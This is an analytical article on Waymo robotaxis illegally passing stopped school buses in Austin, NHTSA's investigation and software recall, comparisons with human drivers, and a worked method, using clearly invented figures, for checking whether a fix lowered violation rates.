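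Most of the incidents came after the fix, but whether the rate fell depends on how long each period lasted and how far the taxis drove. The fleet drove roughly two million miles a week with the faulty software for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November 2025. In the first half of 2026, it averaged nearly four million miles a week. If NHTSA's count runs to the autumn of 2026, the taxis drove several times as far on school days after the fix as before it, and a small majority of incidents after the fix would mean that the rate had fallen sharply. If the count stops in January 2026, when Waymo's answers to NHTSA's first questions were due, the later period had only about six school weeks, and the rate would hardly have fallen and might have risen.

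NHTSA says most of the Waymo school-bus incidents it counted came after the fix, but the public list from Austin has 19 violations before the fix and only six after it. NHTSA must therefore know of many incidents elsewhere, or have counted Austin's differently. It has the figures to tell which, but outsiders don't, because it marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

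### Waymo's position and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its taxis handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. He said he was confident they were safer around buses than human drivers, but gave no figures. The company refused to take its taxis off the road during the roughly eight hours a day when Austin's school buses are busiest, telling the school district that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

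State directors of pupil transport estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Even so, Koopman thinks Waymo is about ten times worse. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo taxis in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly 7,000 by human drivers in an area of about 700,000 residents, or about one per 100 people.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. NHTSA's estimates from October 2025 imply that each Waymo taxi drove about 1,000 miles a week. A typical private car covers perhaps 250, so adjusting for mileage would reduce Koopman's factor of ten to about three. This adjustment is still rough, because the right measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and nobody has published those numbers for Waymo or for human drivers. On the public evidence, Waymo's claim to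 have been better than human drivers in late 2025 is unproven and looks doubtful.

Koopman also argues that people learn faster. He relies on Pickford's statement, in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that about 98 per cent of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. But if only about one driver in 100 gets a ticket in a semester, nearly all ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing. Violations have fallen from at least 10,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the camera programme began, which is better evidence that tickets work.

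The strongest argument for letting the taxis drive is that a single violation rarely causes a death. NHTSA counts 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023. At 42 million violations a year, that is at most about one death per 12 million violations. Waymo's few dozen violations therefore posed a small total risk, and replacing its trips with human drivers would also have carried risk, given Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes. However, Waymo's violations may have been more dangerous than average. In one of the Austin videos, a taxi drove off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

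Waymo also had less disruptive options than a citywide pause. Koopman suggests keeping the taxis away from scheduled bus stops at the pick-up times that school districts publish. During the later construction-zone recall, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA. It could have limited driving near school buses in the same way until it had evidence that the fix worked.

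### How to check a remedy

NHTSA's letter to Waymo of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), is a good model for a remedy check, though the agency wrote it to investigate the original fault. It defines the problem as a taxi passing a school bus at any time while the stop arm is out, or while the bus is preparing to load, loading or finishing, whatever the software's reason. The January incident is a failure to solve the problem under that definition, but would not count under the recall's.

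In the letter, NHTSA also asked how many times each taxi had encountered a stopped school bus. For every incident, it requested the exact software version, how Waymo had learned of the incident, whether a remote worker was involved, an account of the software's reasoning, and video from 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after. With these answers, a reviewer can calculate violation rates before and after the fix and sort the remaining violations by cause.

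The following figures are invented to show how such a check works:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a stopped school bus | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| All violations | 40 | 60 |
| Taxi moved to get out of the bus's way | 30 | 3 |
| Taxi did not recognise the signals | 8 | 27 |
| Remote worker gave a wrong answer | 2 | 30 |
| Violations per 10,000 encounters | 20 | 4 |

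Sixty of the 100 violations happened after the fix, yet the violation rate fell by 80 per cent. The fault that the fix targeted fell from 15 to 0.2 per 10,000 encounters. A company that checked only for that fault would report a 99 per cent reduction and might not investigate further.

Wrong answers from remote workers rose from one to two per 10,000 encounters and now account for half of all violations. The fix might have caused the increase, for example by making taxis ask for help more often. But with only two earlier cases, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The reviewer can't yet attribute the increase to the fix, but does know that remote workers' wrong answers are the next problem to work on.

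The reviewer should also ask how many violations the company missed. Suppose bus cameras in one district recorded 20 violations after the fix, and the company had found 16 of them in its own logs. If it misses one in five everywhere, the real total is about 75, and the later rate is 5 per 10,000 instead of 4. The reviewer should correct the earlier rate in the same way, because a company that starts looking harder after a recall will find more violations even if its cars drive no worse.

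The two periods have to be comparable in other ways too. Few school buses run in summer, and buses in a new city may have different lights. If the company starts routing its taxis away from bus stops, violations will fall because the taxis encounter fewer buses. That protects children but doesn't show whether the software has improved.

Once the violations stop, the 3/n rule gives the number of encounters needed to support a claim about their rate. To say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in a violation, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters in a row without one. Peña's "thousands" of encounters a week could mean 2,000 to 10,000. At that rate, Waymo could test a fix to this standard in three to 15 weeks, within one school term, provided that the software stayed the same and somebody caught every violation. A single violation in that time would raise the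 requirement to about 47,000 encounters.
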